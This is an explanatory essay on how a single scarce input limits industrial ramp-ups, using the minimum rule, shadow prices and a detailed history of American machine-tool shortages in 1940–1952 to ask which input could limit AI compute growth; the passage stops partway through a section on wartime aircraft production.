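# How a single slow input limited past industrial ramp-ups, and which input could limit AI compute

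## What it means for one input to limit a ramp-up

A ramp-up is a rapid, deliberate expansion of an industry's output over a few years. Its limiting input is the one whose supply sets total output at a given time, so adding more of any other input doesn't increase output. American arms makers faced such a limit in 1940, when they needed machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes and grinders, that shape metal) faster than toolmakers could build them. The companies now expanding AI compute, the calculating capacity that trains and runs AI systems, face more possible limiting inputs than those arms makers did, including memory chips, electrical transformers and connections to the power grid.

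### The minimum rule

The idea comes from farming. In 1828 the German agronomist Carl Sprengel wrote that when a plant needs twelve substances, "it will not grow if any one of these is missing", and that it will grow poorly if any one falls short. He was explaining why spreading salt improved some farmers' crops but not others'. He reasoned that the fields that didn't improve either had enough salt already or lacked something else. The rule is usually named after the chemist Justus von Liebig, who published a fuller version in 1855. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*, a 1999 paper by van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, traced it back to Sprengel and proposed naming it after both men.

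Liebig held that soil lacking one nutrient is barren for every crop that needs it. He added that, in the same weather, yields rise in proportion to the nutrients a farmer supplies, but that adding more of them to soil already rich in them does not raise yields. On a graph, yield rises in a straight line and then levels off.

The economist Wassily Leontief later gave industry the same relation, on the assumption that a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions: a car takes four tires and one steering wheel, and a fifth tire does not replace the wheel. In the notation of Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, output is the minimum of a row of fractions, each of them an input divided by the amount that one unit of product requires. In words:

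output = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per unit)

The supplies here are flows, measured per month or per year. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva also distinguish the resources that a process uses up from the "funds", such as machines, that it needs but does not use up. The formula can still include a machine if we count its throughput, the work it does in a year. A machine that arrives in December therefore adds almost nothing to that year's supply.

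An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. The product is an accelerator, a chip package built for AI calculation, such as a data-center GPU. Each one needs a logic chip to do the calculating, eight stacks of memory, a place on a packaging line that joins the chip and memory, and power to run.

| Input | Supply in one year | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators this allows | Idle when output is 7 million |
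|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 3 million |
| Packaging places | 9 million | 1 | 9 million | 2 million |
| Power | enough for 8 million | 1 share | 8 million | enough for 1 million |
| Memory stacks | 56 million | 8 | 7 million | none |

Memory limits output to 7 million, so a new packaging plant or power station would not raise it. Eight million more memory stacks would raise output to 8 million. At that point power becomes the limiting input, and any further memory would go unused. Getting from 8 million to 9 million takes more power and more memory, and going past 9 million also takes more packaging.

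Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, and a less realistic one over longer periods. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk*, which models the economic damage from heat, adopts it because heat stress is concentrated in short periods, when firms may find no suitable substitute. Over a few years, designers can change the proportions. If they cut the memory to seven stacks per accelerator, the same 56 million stacks would supply 8 million accelerators, though each would be somewhat worse.

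Biologists have a similar complaint about the minimum rule in living things. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, compared the rule with data on algae and plants whose growth was limited by two nutrients at once, and judged it less accurate than two rival formulas. They also object that one common form of the rule assumes an organism's chemical composition is fixed, and so handles adaptation badly. Industry can adapt too, so the rule would probably work well over months but need more and more correction over a decade.

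### Shadow prices, and the difference between limiting and expensive

The shadow price of an input is the output gained from one more unit of it. In the example, a memory stack has a shadow price of one-eighth of an accelerator, while logic, packaging and power each have a shadow price of zero. The shadow price of memory stays at one-eighth for the next 8 million stacks, then drops to zero too.

People can easily misjudge which input has the positive shadow price. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sensitivity analysis and shadow prices* (2013) works through the ramp-up of a fictional computer maker, based on a 1988 teaching case about the company DEC. The firm is launching five tablets and e-readers with two new components "in limited supply", a high-speed memory chip and a disk drive. The product mix that brings in the most revenue uses 36,000 of the 40,000 memory chips and all of the 20,000 drives.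 One more drive would therefore add $800 in sales, but one more memory chip would add nothing. The value of a drive stays at $800 for another 600 drives, at which point the firm has met all the demand for tablets. Losing 5,000 drives to strikes at the drive factory would reduce sales by $4 million.

Demand is also a limit in this calculation. One more customer for the firm's most expensive tablet would bring in $1,040, more than an extra drive would.

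Two inputs can also limit a firm at the same time if it makes more than one product and can shift between them. A companion MIT OpenCourseWare tutorial describes a workshop that makes slingshots and shields and has no spare time for either gathering stones or smoothing them. A small amount of extra time on either task raises profit at a rate of 10 shekels a day, because the workshop can change its mix of products to use it. Accelerator makers have some of this freedom because they can put scarce memory into fewer large accelerators or more small ones.

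The input that limits production need not be the most expensive one. Suppose memory is the limit, and an accelerator sells for $30,000 and costs $14,000 to make, including eight memory stacks at $500 each (these figures are invented too). Even if logic were the largest part of that cost, more logic would add no profit. Eight more memory stacks would allow one more accelerator, adding $16,000 in profit, or $2,000 per stack.

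Tovey (2020), in *Linear Optimization and Duality*, describes the shadow price of a resource as what its user would be willing to pay for an additional unit. But the calculation may already have subtracted the ordinary cost of the resource, as *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* explains. The $2,000 here is the profit left after paying $500 for the stack, so the firm can pay up to $2,500 for it before losing money on the extra accelerator. If the firm treated $2,000 as its maximum, it would turn down stacks at $2,200 and leave profitable accelerators unbuilt.

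A cheap part can thus be worth five times its normal price to a buyer while it limits output. An expensive input that anyone can buy in any quantity may make a ramp-up unprofitable, but it does not limit how many units can be made.

### Long waits and the critical path

Asking which input takes longest to arrive is suited to planning a single project, though people often use that question to identify the input that limits a ramp-up. Since the late 1950s, planners have called the longest chain of dependent steps in a project its "critical path". GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance on project schedules from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that this path determines the earliest date a program can finish.

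If a data center needs a year for its building, six months for its accelerators and three years for its grid connection, and all three start at the same time, the grid connection is the critical path. Finishing the building two months early would not let the data center open any sooner.

Whether grid connections limit the whole industry depends on how many are completed each year. If utilities complete enough connections each year to power 12 million new accelerators, but memory makers deliver only enough stacks for 7 million, then memory is the limiting input. This is true even if every applicant waits three years for a connection, while memory stacks arrive within months of being ordered and are not on any project's critical path.

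Lead time is the time between ordering something and receiving it, and throughput is the amount produced per month or year. The two are easy to confuse because they tend to move together. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has a backlog of 300 orders, it will quote the next customer three years, however quickly it can build a single transformer. That lead time is long because throughput is low. But some products have long lead times because each unit takes a long time to make, and a supplier can still deliver plenty of them every month to customers who ordered early enough.

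The distinction matters less at the start of a ramp-up, because hardly anyone ordered early enough. The grid connections completed this year go to companies that applied three years ago, before the boom, so the wait itself limits output for the first three years.

### A delay, a cap on the level, a cap on the growth rate

What happens after those three years depends on whether the slow input delays the expansion, caps the level of output, or caps the rate at which output grows. The table gives annual output, in millions, for a hypothetical industry that would double every year without shortages.

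| Year | No limit | Delayed by one year | Level capped at 5 million | Growth capped at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 7.6 |

In year 2 the delayed industry is hard to tell from the one with slower growth, since both make about half of what they planned. In year 4 the industry with slower growth looks like the one with a fixed ceiling. In year 5 the delayed industry makes more than three times as much as the capped one and is still doubling, so anyone who took its early shortfall for a ceiling would have badly underestimated its output.

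An input with a long lead time merely delays a ramp-up when its makers can expand as fast as their customers. An input caps the level of output only when its supplier will not or cannot add capacity, and the cap usually lasts until someone opens a new plant. Growth slows for longer when the input's makers can expand only slowly, perhaps because they depend on skilled workers or special machines.

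A delay can slow growth if it lengthens as the industry gets bigger. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, expects this to happen to AI compute. It argues that investors will commit money in stages, waiting to see returns from one stage before paying for the next, and that bigger stages take longer to build. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds around a year to the lead time.

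The invented industry doubles every year, so it takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold. If each tenfold step takes a year longer, growth falls from 100% a year to about 70%. A fixed delay would leave the rate at 100%. Epoch AI projects that the slowdown would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, though elsewhere it estimates that each tenfold step adds eight months of lead time and says four months is plausible.

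The minimum rule applies to the level of each input, but a teaching calculator from Stanford applies it directly to growth rates. Its default settings have chip production growing at 45% a year, network capacity at 35%, memory bandwidth at 28% and energy at 15%, so it calculates that AI compute can grow at 15%.

The page fairly describes the calculator as a "pedagogical toy". The slowest-growing input sets the growth of output only once it is also the scarcest. If an industry had twice as much power as its chips needed, and chips grew 45% a year while power grew 15%, power would not limit output for three years. The settings also compare growth in the total output of chips with the improvement in memory bandwidth from one GPU generation to the next, which are different kinds of quantities. The calculator cannot show whether energy really limits AI compute.

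### Four tests for a limiting input

In a real industry nobody has the full table of supplies and requirements, so an outsider has to work from signs.

One sign that an input is limiting a ramp-up is that other inputs lie idle. In the example, 3 million logic chips have no memory to go with them, and the MIT computer maker has 4,000 memory chips left over. Idle stock is good evidence, but it tends not to last, because suppliers of the plentiful inputs cut back or cancel planned expansion, and after a year or two the inputs seem to be in balance. If the suspected input is also idle, the industry is short of customers.

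When one input limits a ramp-up, its price and lead time should both jump. The Stanford calculator comes with the claim that the most constrained layer can charge the most, and that this explains the very high margins of Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators. That may be right, but a company with few rivals can also charge a lot when supply is ample. Long contracts and price controls can keep prices from rising during a shortage. Lead times can exaggerate a shortage, since buyers who fear one may place the same order with two suppliers and inflate the backlog with units they'll never take. The evidence is much stronger when the price of one input rises sharply while stocks of the others pile up, because weak demand would have lowered all the prices.

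The test closest to the definition is whether an extra unit of the input raises output. Sprengel's farmers ran it each time they spread salt on a field. Industry rarely gets such a clean trial, so one has to wait for something to change the supply, such as a new factory opening, a government diverting supplies from other users, or a fire or strike. A rise in output after supply increases is strong evidence that the input was the limit, but the absence of a rise is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because two inputs can limit output at the same time. Once the industry in the example has 64 million memory stacks and power for 8 million accelerators, adding only memory or only power would not raise output, but losing some of either would cut it. Such ties are probably common in a well-run ramp-up, since nobody wants to pay for capacity that will stand unused.

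Finally, planners cut their targets to match the supply of the limiting input. If accelerator makers announced a target of 10 million units and then lowered it to 7 million, the number that the memory supply allows, that match would be stronger evidence that memory was the limit than the cut itself. Companies also lower targets for other reasons, such as weak sales, and an executive would rather blame a supplier than admit to those.

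### How AI compute is made

The supply chain for AI compute starts with lithography tools made by the Dutch company ASML, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest chip patterns. Chipmakers install these tools, along with many other kinds of equipment, in fabrication plants, or fabs. Taiwan's TSMC is the most important chipmaker for accelerators. A fab prints and etches circuits layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into separate logic chips.

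Expanding this stage is slow. Epoch AI estimates, using figures up to mid-2025, that new equipment takes 12 to 18 months to be delivered to a fab. It also estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including installation and the climb to good yields, and that a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years.

Memory comes from other companies and other fabs. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor to shorten the distance data travels. Advanced packaging then joins the logic chips and memory stacks into one working unit. TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS. This is the first step in the chain where the minimum rule applies, because logic chips and memory are useless without each other, and neither can be used until a packaging line has room for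 them.

Server makers mount the finished accelerators on boards, add ordinary processors, networking and cooling equipment, and assemble the servers in racks. Epoch AI estimates that a buyer of tens of thousands of accelerators waits roughly half a year.

The racks go into a data center, which needs power. Large sites draw it from the transmission grid through large power transformers, custom-built units that change the voltage and often weigh hundreds of tons. The site first needs interconnection, which covers the study, approval and construction required to connect a power plant or a large user to the grid. Some companies also build their own power plants.

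Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center takes one to two years to build, and that a very large one, or a large power plant, takes two to three. But Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years.

The example left out that an accelerator needs power for as long as it runs, while the other inputs, such as memory stacks, are needed only to build it. The power available for new machines in any year is therefore whatever utilities and power plants have added, plus whatever owners free up by switching off old machines.

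## Machine tools in American rearmament, 1940–1942 and 1950–1952

The United States ran short of machine tools twice in twelve years, first while it armed for the Second World War and again after the Korean War began in June 1950. TIME reported that the machine tool industry was the first to be called a "bottleneck" when talk of national defense began in Washington around 1940. The Korean War shortage is better documented because a Senate committee questioned toolmakers, their customers and government officials about it in early 1952, while the shortage continued.

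### Why toolmakers were slow to expand

American industry spent very little on machine tools compared with what it made with them. TIME put normal purchases before the war at $100 million to $150 million a year, while the country made $2 billion to $3 billion worth of cars.

The firms that built the tools were small. TIME counted about 800, all family-owned. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business, in *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), counted about 300, with an average of 200 to 250 workers and about $800,000 invested. In the autumn of 1939, TIME's *Bottlenecks* described them as short of capital to expand and troubled by their own obsolete equipment.

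Toolmakers worked more like craftsmen than like car makers. A machine tool has to be very accurate to cut accurate parts, so skilled workers fitted many of its surfaces by hand. A specialized tool could take up to two years to build. TIME reported that in 1951 the biggest American toolmaker, Cincinnati Milling Machine, still made its milling machines almost by hand and turned out only ten or twelve a week. For special jobs, its engineers had to invent the machine first. One aircraft company sent them a book describing a new kind of bomber landing gear and left them to work out how to make it.

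Toolmakers also needed machine tools to make machine tools. A new lathe could go to an engine plant to produce engines sooner, or to a toolmaker to build more lathes for later. This dependence caps the industry's rate of growth rather than its level of output. The industry can still grow fast, but only if it keeps some of its output when customers want it most.

The United States already had many machine tools, but most were old. In 1939, Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland toolmaker, surveyed 251 users and found that they had bought 67% of their 120,864 tools before 1928.

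New tools took a long time to affect the fighting. In 1942, TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reported that soldiers were using weapons made six months earlier, in plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered late in 1940. On the same timetable, the tools of 1942 would produce weapons that went into action in late 1943 or 1944.

### Output from 1938 to 1942

A 1941 account, which a history blog reprinted as *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), put American machine-tool output at $145 million in 1938. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* gave deliveries of $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. The toolmakers' trade association gave a lower figure for 1941, $775 million. Output peaked at $1,540 million in 1942, according to testimony to the Senate committee.

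| Year | Output, in millions | Toolmakers' workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $145 | about 20,000 |
| 1939 | $200 | 43,000 |
| 1940 | $450 | |
| 1941 | $750 to $840 | 100,000 to 110,000 |
| 1942 | $1,540 | |

The worker counts for 1938 and 1939 come from different sources and probably cover different sets of firms, since employment is unlikely to have doubled while output rose by little more than a third.

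Measured in dollars, annual machine-tool output in 1942 was 7.7 times that of 1939 and 10.6 times that of 1938. The Senate committee wrote of an increase to more than ten times the prewar average within three years. Rosenblatt (2018), who argues that government guarantees rather than the market drove the wartime expansion, gives a similar increase in the number of machines, from 34,000 in 1938 to 307,000 in 1942, or ninefold. A popular history of wartime aircraft production puts the growth in annual output at fifty-fold, much more than these figures support.

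Fifty-fold growth would require a starting point of about $31 million a year, roughly a fifth of what the industry produced in 1938. Output could plausibly have been that low only at the bottom of the Depression, and even from there, Rosenblatt's count of machines rises only about thirty-fold, from 10,000 a year in 1931–34. The evidence for eight- to ten-fold growth during the ramp-up itself is much stronger.

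From 1939 to 1942 the American machine tool industry nearly doubled its output every year, but it remained a bottleneck because arms makers wanted tools even faster. For 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of the war economy, asked toolmakers for $166 million worth of tools a month, or about $2 billion over the year, and they delivered roughly three-quarters of that.

Only part of this growth came from hiring. Between 1939 and 1941 toolmakers' payrolls grew 2.6 times while deliveries grew 4.2 times. Other companies made up some of the difference by producing parts or whole machines under contract. Longer hours must have helped too. *Earnings in the Manufacture of Industrial Machinery, 1942* (Brown and Clark, 1943) reported that makers of machine-tool accessories had tripled their workforce since the start of the war but almost quadrupled total hours, so each employee was working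 close to a third longer.

Foreign customers gave the industry an early start. Exports normally took 20% to 25% of output, but TIME reported a best guess that their share had risen to close to 50% as Britain, France and Sweden equipped their arms factories. By the time of Pearl Harbor, toolmakers were delivering $100 million worth of tools a month.

The number of tools an arms maker needed could also vary. The head of the toolmakers' association described a special drilling machine that finished a job on an aircraft engine's crankcase in 23 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 12 minutes by the old method. A few machines like that could do the work of many ordinary ones, but someone had to design them first.

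### The fear of overcapacity

Even with full order books, toolmakers had a good reason not to expand, because machine tools last so long that orders could fall sharply once factories had enough of them. The tax authorities put the life of a milling machine at 20 years and that of a turret lathe at 25. If factories own 100 machines that each last 20 years, they replace 5 a year. To reach 200 machines within four years, they have to buy another 25 a year, which raises orders from 5 a year to 30. Orders then fall back to 5 a year for 16 years, until the first of the extra machines wears out.

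A toolmaker who builds enough capacity to fill those orders on time will therefore need only a sixth of it for most of the next two decades. He can charge enough during the boom to pay off the new plant in four years, get someone else to bear the loss, or let customers wait, which costs him very little. The same calculation applies to any supplier of long-lived equipment whose customers are in a hurry, including the makers of EUV lithography tools.

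American toolmakers had paid for much of their own expansion in the First World War and were left afterward with empty plants and years of debt. According to Rosenblatt, this is why they moved so slowly on the orders that arrived in the summer of 1940. The 1941 account described a few of the best-known builders as still "backward" in raising production. In 1942 TIME estimated that the industry was doing ten normal years' work in one and might have little to do until 1954.

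The wartime government took over much of the risk. According to Rosenblatt, its Defense Plant Corporation, a lender set up in 1940, paid for 35 new machine-tool plants and for the machinery in 131 other factories. It usually kept ownership of a plant and leased it to the company that ran it. It also organized "pool orders", which let toolmakers start building before any arms maker had placed a firm order, and advanced the toolmakers 30% of the money. Companies that built their own defense plants could write off the cost against tax over five years instead of twenty. In April 1941 President Roosevelt urged the machine-tool industry to work around the clock, seven days a week.

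It is hard to tell how much of the growth these measures caused. The corporation lent toolmakers $284 million in 1941 and $1.3 billion in 1942. Output had already quadrupled by the end of 1941, so most of the money arrived in time for only the last doubling. Donald Nelson, who led the War Production Board, recalled that the bottleneck widened a little but always stayed narrow.

The toolmakers' fears came true after 1945. The government sold about 300,000 surplus machine tools for about 15 cents on the dollar according to TIME, or 20 cents according to the Senate committee. Factories had little need for new tools anyway, because 62% of American machine tools were less than ten years old in 1945, up from 28% in 1940, according to American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change*. By July 1950, just after the Korean War began, toolmakers were shipping about $25 million worth of tools a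 month, a fifth of the monthly average for 1942.

### The shortage after 1950

Shipments rose to about $48 million in July 1951 and to about $86 million in January 1952. The backlog fell from 23 months of output to 17 over roughly the same period. These figures come from Swan Bergstrom, who ran the metalworking division of the National Production Authority, the agency that rationed industrial goods. Bergstrom, a vice president on loan from Cincinnati Milling Machine, called the progress "spectacular".

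The total value of undelivered orders was probably still growing. Multiplying the months of backlog by monthly shipments gives about $1.1 billion in July 1951 and $1.5 billion in early 1952. The wait nevertheless got shorter because toolmakers were working faster.

Bergstrom expected the industry to reach a rate of $1,380 million a year by July 1952, and he told the Senate committee that this compared well with the 1942 peak even after allowing for higher prices. Other testimony makes that doubtful. A small manufacturer in Florida said that an automatic screw machine he bought for about $10,000 in 1945 now cost $20,500. The Bullard Company of Connecticut was making 75 to 80 machines a month, against 300 at its wartime peak, and Warner & Swasey was making 213 against 750. But some machines had become more complex, such as Bullard's vertical turret lathe, which had grown from just over 300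 parts to about 850. Real output in 1952 was therefore probably well below the wartime peak, though by less than the machine counts suggest.

Customers across the country were waiting for machine tools. An Alabama machine shop with 22 employees asked for a surface grinder and learned it could not count on delivery in less than 15 months. A Houston pipe-fittings company had tried since August 1950 to buy nine machines and had received one by February 1952. Price controls held down the price of new tools, so the shortage raised the price of used ones instead. A lathe that had sold new for about $9,000 around 1938 now sold secondhand for $12,000 to $14,000.

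The shortage was of particular kinds of machine, especially large ones, and lacking one kind could leave a shop's other machines idle. William Canterbury's company in Rockford, Illinois, had 38 idle machines and had cut its workforce from 50 people to 5, largely because it could not get automatic screw machines and so could not win defense contracts.

The government tried to divert machine tools from other users to arms makers. It reserved 70% of new output for the armed services and their contractors, and exports fell to 10% of production from a normal 20%. Agencies also searched for surplus tools that schools had bought cheaply after World War II. One buyer, the Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, had 20 students. It reportedly acquired 62 machine tools for $4,480, and its records showed that it had recently sold 36 for $152,500. By May 1952, agencies had located 2,681 tools in schools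 but had assigned only 397 to defense work.

A mission to Japan, looking for American-made tools of the types in short supply, did worse. It inspected about 26,000 machines that the occupation authorities were holding for war reparations and listed about 150 as acceptable. The Defense Department said that its most urgent programs alone still lacked 8,200 critical tools.

### Tools for the jet engines

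The shortage of machine tools hurt jet engine production most. In the Second World War, engine makers had kept ahead of the companies building airframes, but by 1952 engine production limited how fast military aircraft could be built. Harold Boyer, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, told the Senate committee that the Air Force's first requirement after the Korean War began was 2,400 engines a month. Planners cut this in stages to 800 and moved the peak of production from 1953 to 1955. Boyer said the lack of machine tools was an important reason for the cuts.

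Manufacturers gave the committee counts of the tools they needed and the tools they had received by mid-March 1952.

| Product | Manufacturer | Tools needed | Tools received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-40 jet engine | Westinghouse | 3,800 | 2,000 | 53% |
| J-65 jet engine | Buick | 7,296 | 1,140 | 16% |
| CD-850 tank transmission | Buick | 2,859 | 1,988 | 70% |

Westinghouse had more than half of its machine tools but could not start production. Of the 1,800 it still lacked, 400 were critical, and a Navy admiral testified that the company could not make the engine without them. The minimum rule therefore applied within a single factory, where the lack of any one of the 400 held up 2,000 other tools.

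Buick was in a similar position with the J-65. Before full production it wanted a pilot line, which in theory has one tool of every type the job requires. The line required 1,984 tools, and Buick had 507. Its managers worked out that they could get by with 125 more if they improvised and used their own toolroom, but they could not get satisfactory delivery dates even for those. Some of the promised dates ran into 1954. Buick had 70% of its tools for the tank transmission and was already producing it by making some parts in its own tool shop, though more slowly than its schedule required.

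Pratt & Whitney, which was already making engines, did better. In the summer of 1950, the armed services asked it to double production in 9 months and triple it in 15. It doubled production in 15 months and expected to triple it in 24. Fred Rentschler of United Aircraft, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, said in TIME's 1951 article *Mr. Horsepower* that, by the industry's rule of thumb, a maker going all out can triple its rate in the first year and reach seven times the original rate in the second. Pratt & Whitney expected to take twice as long to triple its rate. It had found about half of its government-supplied machines in military reserves and had ordered another 87 from Germany and Switzerland, but toolmakers had promised only 288 of the 547 machines it needed in the first quarter of 1952.

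### The July 1951 directive

Machine-tool makers went to Washington for help in September 1950 but got none. TIME reported in 1951 that one senior production official thought machine tools "no more important than pots & pans". The Office of Defense Mobilization did not issue a directive ordering the agencies to act together until July 9, 1951, more than a year after the Korean War began.

Price ceilings were one of the worst problems. In January 1951 the government froze prices at the level of goods shipped in the preceding weeks. A machine tool took 6 to 12 months to build, so many of the tools shipped in those weeks had been priced before the Korean War. A toolmaker who expanded would pay 1951 wages and sell at early-1950 prices. In August the price-control office raised the ceiling to allow for the industry's depressed state before the war. TIME's *Troubleshooter* put the increase at 12%.

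The shortage of materials took longer to fix. Toolmakers had received some preference since May 1951, but steel mills were still refusing their orders that autumn. In December the National Production Authority gave them the same priority rating as the armed services and the atomic energy program, as part of a wider system for allocating metals. The committee's figures for Bullard suggest that this worked. In the first quarter of 1952 the company received 1,975 of the 1,995 tons of carbon steel it had first requested, and it later returned some. Since August 1951, toolmakers had also had first priority in buying machine tools for their own plants.

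The government revived pool orders and placed more than $1 billion worth, so that toolmakers could start building without waiting for arms makers to sign contracts. If no contractor wanted a finished machine, the government would take it. This guarantee addressed the fear of overcapacity, but it covered only the machines on order, not the risk that toolmakers' plants would sit idle afterward. Fast tax write-offs on $176 million worth of new facilities helped offset that risk.

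To help the industry keep its skilled workers, the draft authorities offered deferments, the Defense Department asked the services not to call up reserve officers who were making machine tools, and a wage board dealt quickly with requests for raises. These steps could not produce new skilled workers, and Warner & Swasey had too few experienced workers to train the nearly 1,000 people it hired in late 1950.

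Finally, toolmakers subcontracted more work. With the agency's help, they placed subcontracts with 1,200 firms, more than a thousand of which had 5 to 50 employees. The subcontractors accounted for over 20% of output, a higher share than in 1942. Toolmakers said the precision of the work limited how much more they could subcontract.

Bergstrom called the directive the turning point and noted that production had nearly doubled in the six months after it. But July 1951 was an unusually weak month, so starting from it makes the increase look larger. Monthly estimates in the Senate committee's report show shipments rising by 60% between January and June 1951, from $33.8 million to $54 million, before the directive was issued. They fell to $42.8 million in July (lower than Bergstrom's figure for the same month) and reached $78.3 million in December, 45% above June. Part of that 45% rise may reflect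 the higher prices that toolmakers could charge from August.

The timing also casts doubt on the directive's early effect, because a toolmaker who started a machine in August 1951 would not normally have finished it before February 1952. Priority for parts could help sooner by letting toolmakers complete nearly finished machines. One New England toolmaker complained to TIME of a machine that was complete "except for a lousy little electric starter". Growth might also have stalled without relief, since toolmakers were losing money on old prices and running short of metal. On this evidence, the directive probably sustained an expansion already under way, and its larger effects would have come in 1952.

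### The Bullard–Fisher order

The government also tried to bring in a new producer. In January 1951 the Air Force wanted more vertical turret lathes than Bullard could make. These machines turn heavy round parts such as those in jet engines. Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, was to build 757 of Bullard's 42-inch model under a subcontract, while Bullard sold and serviced them.

The parties spent months arguing over the price. A machine from Bullard's own plant sold for about $38,000, but one from Fisher would cost $90,608, including $15,304 for Bullard. Even without Bullard's share, Fisher's price was about twice Bullard's. On September 12, 1951, the Under Secretary of the Air Force, Roswell Gilpatric, urged the National Production Authority to go ahead regardless of price, because the Air Force could take every such machine that anyone made in the coming months. Bullard received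 a contract that month, with $10 million in initial funding.

In November Bullard wrote that it could find no contractors who needed the Fisher machines. The Air Force checked its requirements and agreed. The government cancelled the order on February 6, 1952, when Fisher was weeks from delivering its first lathe.

The Senate committee received reports that Bullard had dragged out the talks, added its markup to scare off buyers and made only a halfhearted effort to sell, for fear of creating a major competitor. Bullard did have a motive, because a toolmaker has little reason to teach General Motors how to make his best product, and even less when he expects a slump. But Air Force officials said that they had seen no delaying tactics, and that price-control rules had caused most of the delay before August. Bullard also had some financial reason to sell, because it would have received only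 $3,978, instead of $15,304, for each machine that went into government storage.

The official explanation was that contractors had switched to other types of machine and that the Air Force had cut its aircraft schedules. The committee found this hard to believe, and Boyer thought the cancellation was a mistake. Customers who ordered the same 42-inch lathe from Bullard in March 1952 still faced a wait of about a year. They may have preferred waiting to paying more than double, in which case the shortage was real but they would not pay $90,000 a machine to avoid it. The Air Force had been ready to buy at any price in September but had no use for the machines by the winter, so a supplier who had built a plant because of Gilpatric's letter would have lost the orders it expected.

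### Other causes of the delay

Clay Bedford, the production expert the government brought in to break the machine-tool bottleneck, told the Senate committee that the country was short of tools, but that the "greatest single contributing factor" to the delay was the country's neglect of development between the wars. He meant especially process engineering, the work of deciding how to manufacture a product after it is designed. In 1951, manufacturers were designing weapons, working out how to make them and trying to produce them at the same time. They couldn't order the right tools until they knew what the tools had to do, so they ordered them late and received them late.

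Bedford knew the program as well as anyone, but his explanation placed the fault in the years before his appointment, which spared him blame. If he was right, part of the delay in getting tools came from waiting for engineers, and spare capacity at the toolmakers could not have removed that part. The tool counts cannot show whether he was right, because a tool missing from an engine plant is counted the same way whether the toolmaker was slow or the order was late.

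Officials also had no agreed list of which weapons should get tools first when Bergstrom arrived in October 1951 and asked for one. The armed services produced it in January 1952, 18 months after the Korean War began, but avoided most of the hard choices. Fifteen programs, five for each service, shared the top category with no ranking among them. Below them, the Air Force, Navy and Army took turns naming about 275 more. Boyer and Gilpatric testified that the services had tossed a coin for the first turn, but the chairman of the Munitions Board denied that the Joint Chiefs settled such questions that way.

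A hypothetical example shows why the list mattered. If two engine plants each need 4,000 tools to start, and toolmakers have delivered 4,000 in all, sending them all to one plant produces engines, while splitting them equally produces none. Boyer said that in practice every program was partly equipped, with "nothing coming out the back door". Bergstrom believed that if there had been a list a year earlier, the same tools would already have produced far more weapons. Pratt & Whitney's managers thought the poor priority system had probably held them back as much as the tool shortage. Buick's master mechanic called its priority rating "just a hunting license", because contractors with better ratings kept taking the machines Buick had found.

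The government added to the demand for tools by choosing to build capacity it did not intend to use immediately. TIME reported that the government aimed to be able to make 216,000 jet engines a year by 1953, several times the number in any schedule Boyer described. Building this extra capacity spread tools and skilled workers over more plants. The same article attributed the low output of engines to shortages of rare metals as well as machine tools.

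The fall from 2,400 engines a month to 800 is therefore a poor measure of the effect of the machine-tool shortage. Boyer thought the early schedules were "completely unrealistic". He said planners made the first cuts mainly because industry could not meet the schedules, but that the last broad cut was due "strictly to budgetary limitations". He did not say how many engines each cut removed. Shortages of particular kinds of machine tools clearly limited production at Westinghouse and Buick in March 1952, and were probably the main limit on engine production nationally in the first year of the war. Money was also a limit by the time planners settled on 800 engines a month.

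Those cuts also helped to end the shortage. Boyer attributed some of the relief in early 1952 to the longer schedules, which let contractors take their tools later. Toolmakers were already complaining of cancelled orders. In March shipments exceeded new orders for the first time since the war began. In May they exceeded them by 13%, and Bullard's sales manager had begun to wonder whether the demand he was expanding to meet would last.

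## Materials and skilled labor

Machine tools were only the first input to limit American aircraft production in the Second World War. In 1940 and 1941, aircraft makers were short of factories and of tools to put in them. As new plants opened, they ran short of metal, and once metal became easier to get, they could not find enough workers. Even so, American factories built aircraft worth about 70 times as much in 1944 as in 1939.

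The minimum rule predicts this sequence, but the shortages overlapped. The *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946) show that in October 1942 planners doubted the country could build more than 112,000 planes in 1943. The official goal was 125,000, with a proposal to raise it to 131,000. The planners blamed shortages of both machine tools and aluminum parts.

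They were right to doubt the goal. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) puts output at just over 96,000 planes even in 1944. The count understates the growth, though, because factories were building more heavy bombers, which is why some planners had wanted to set the goals by weight.

### From factories to metal

Aircraft factories went up quickly, some in as little as 30 days. Chrysler saved steel at one plant by using reinforced concrete. By the end of the war, floor space for making aircraft engines had risen from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million.

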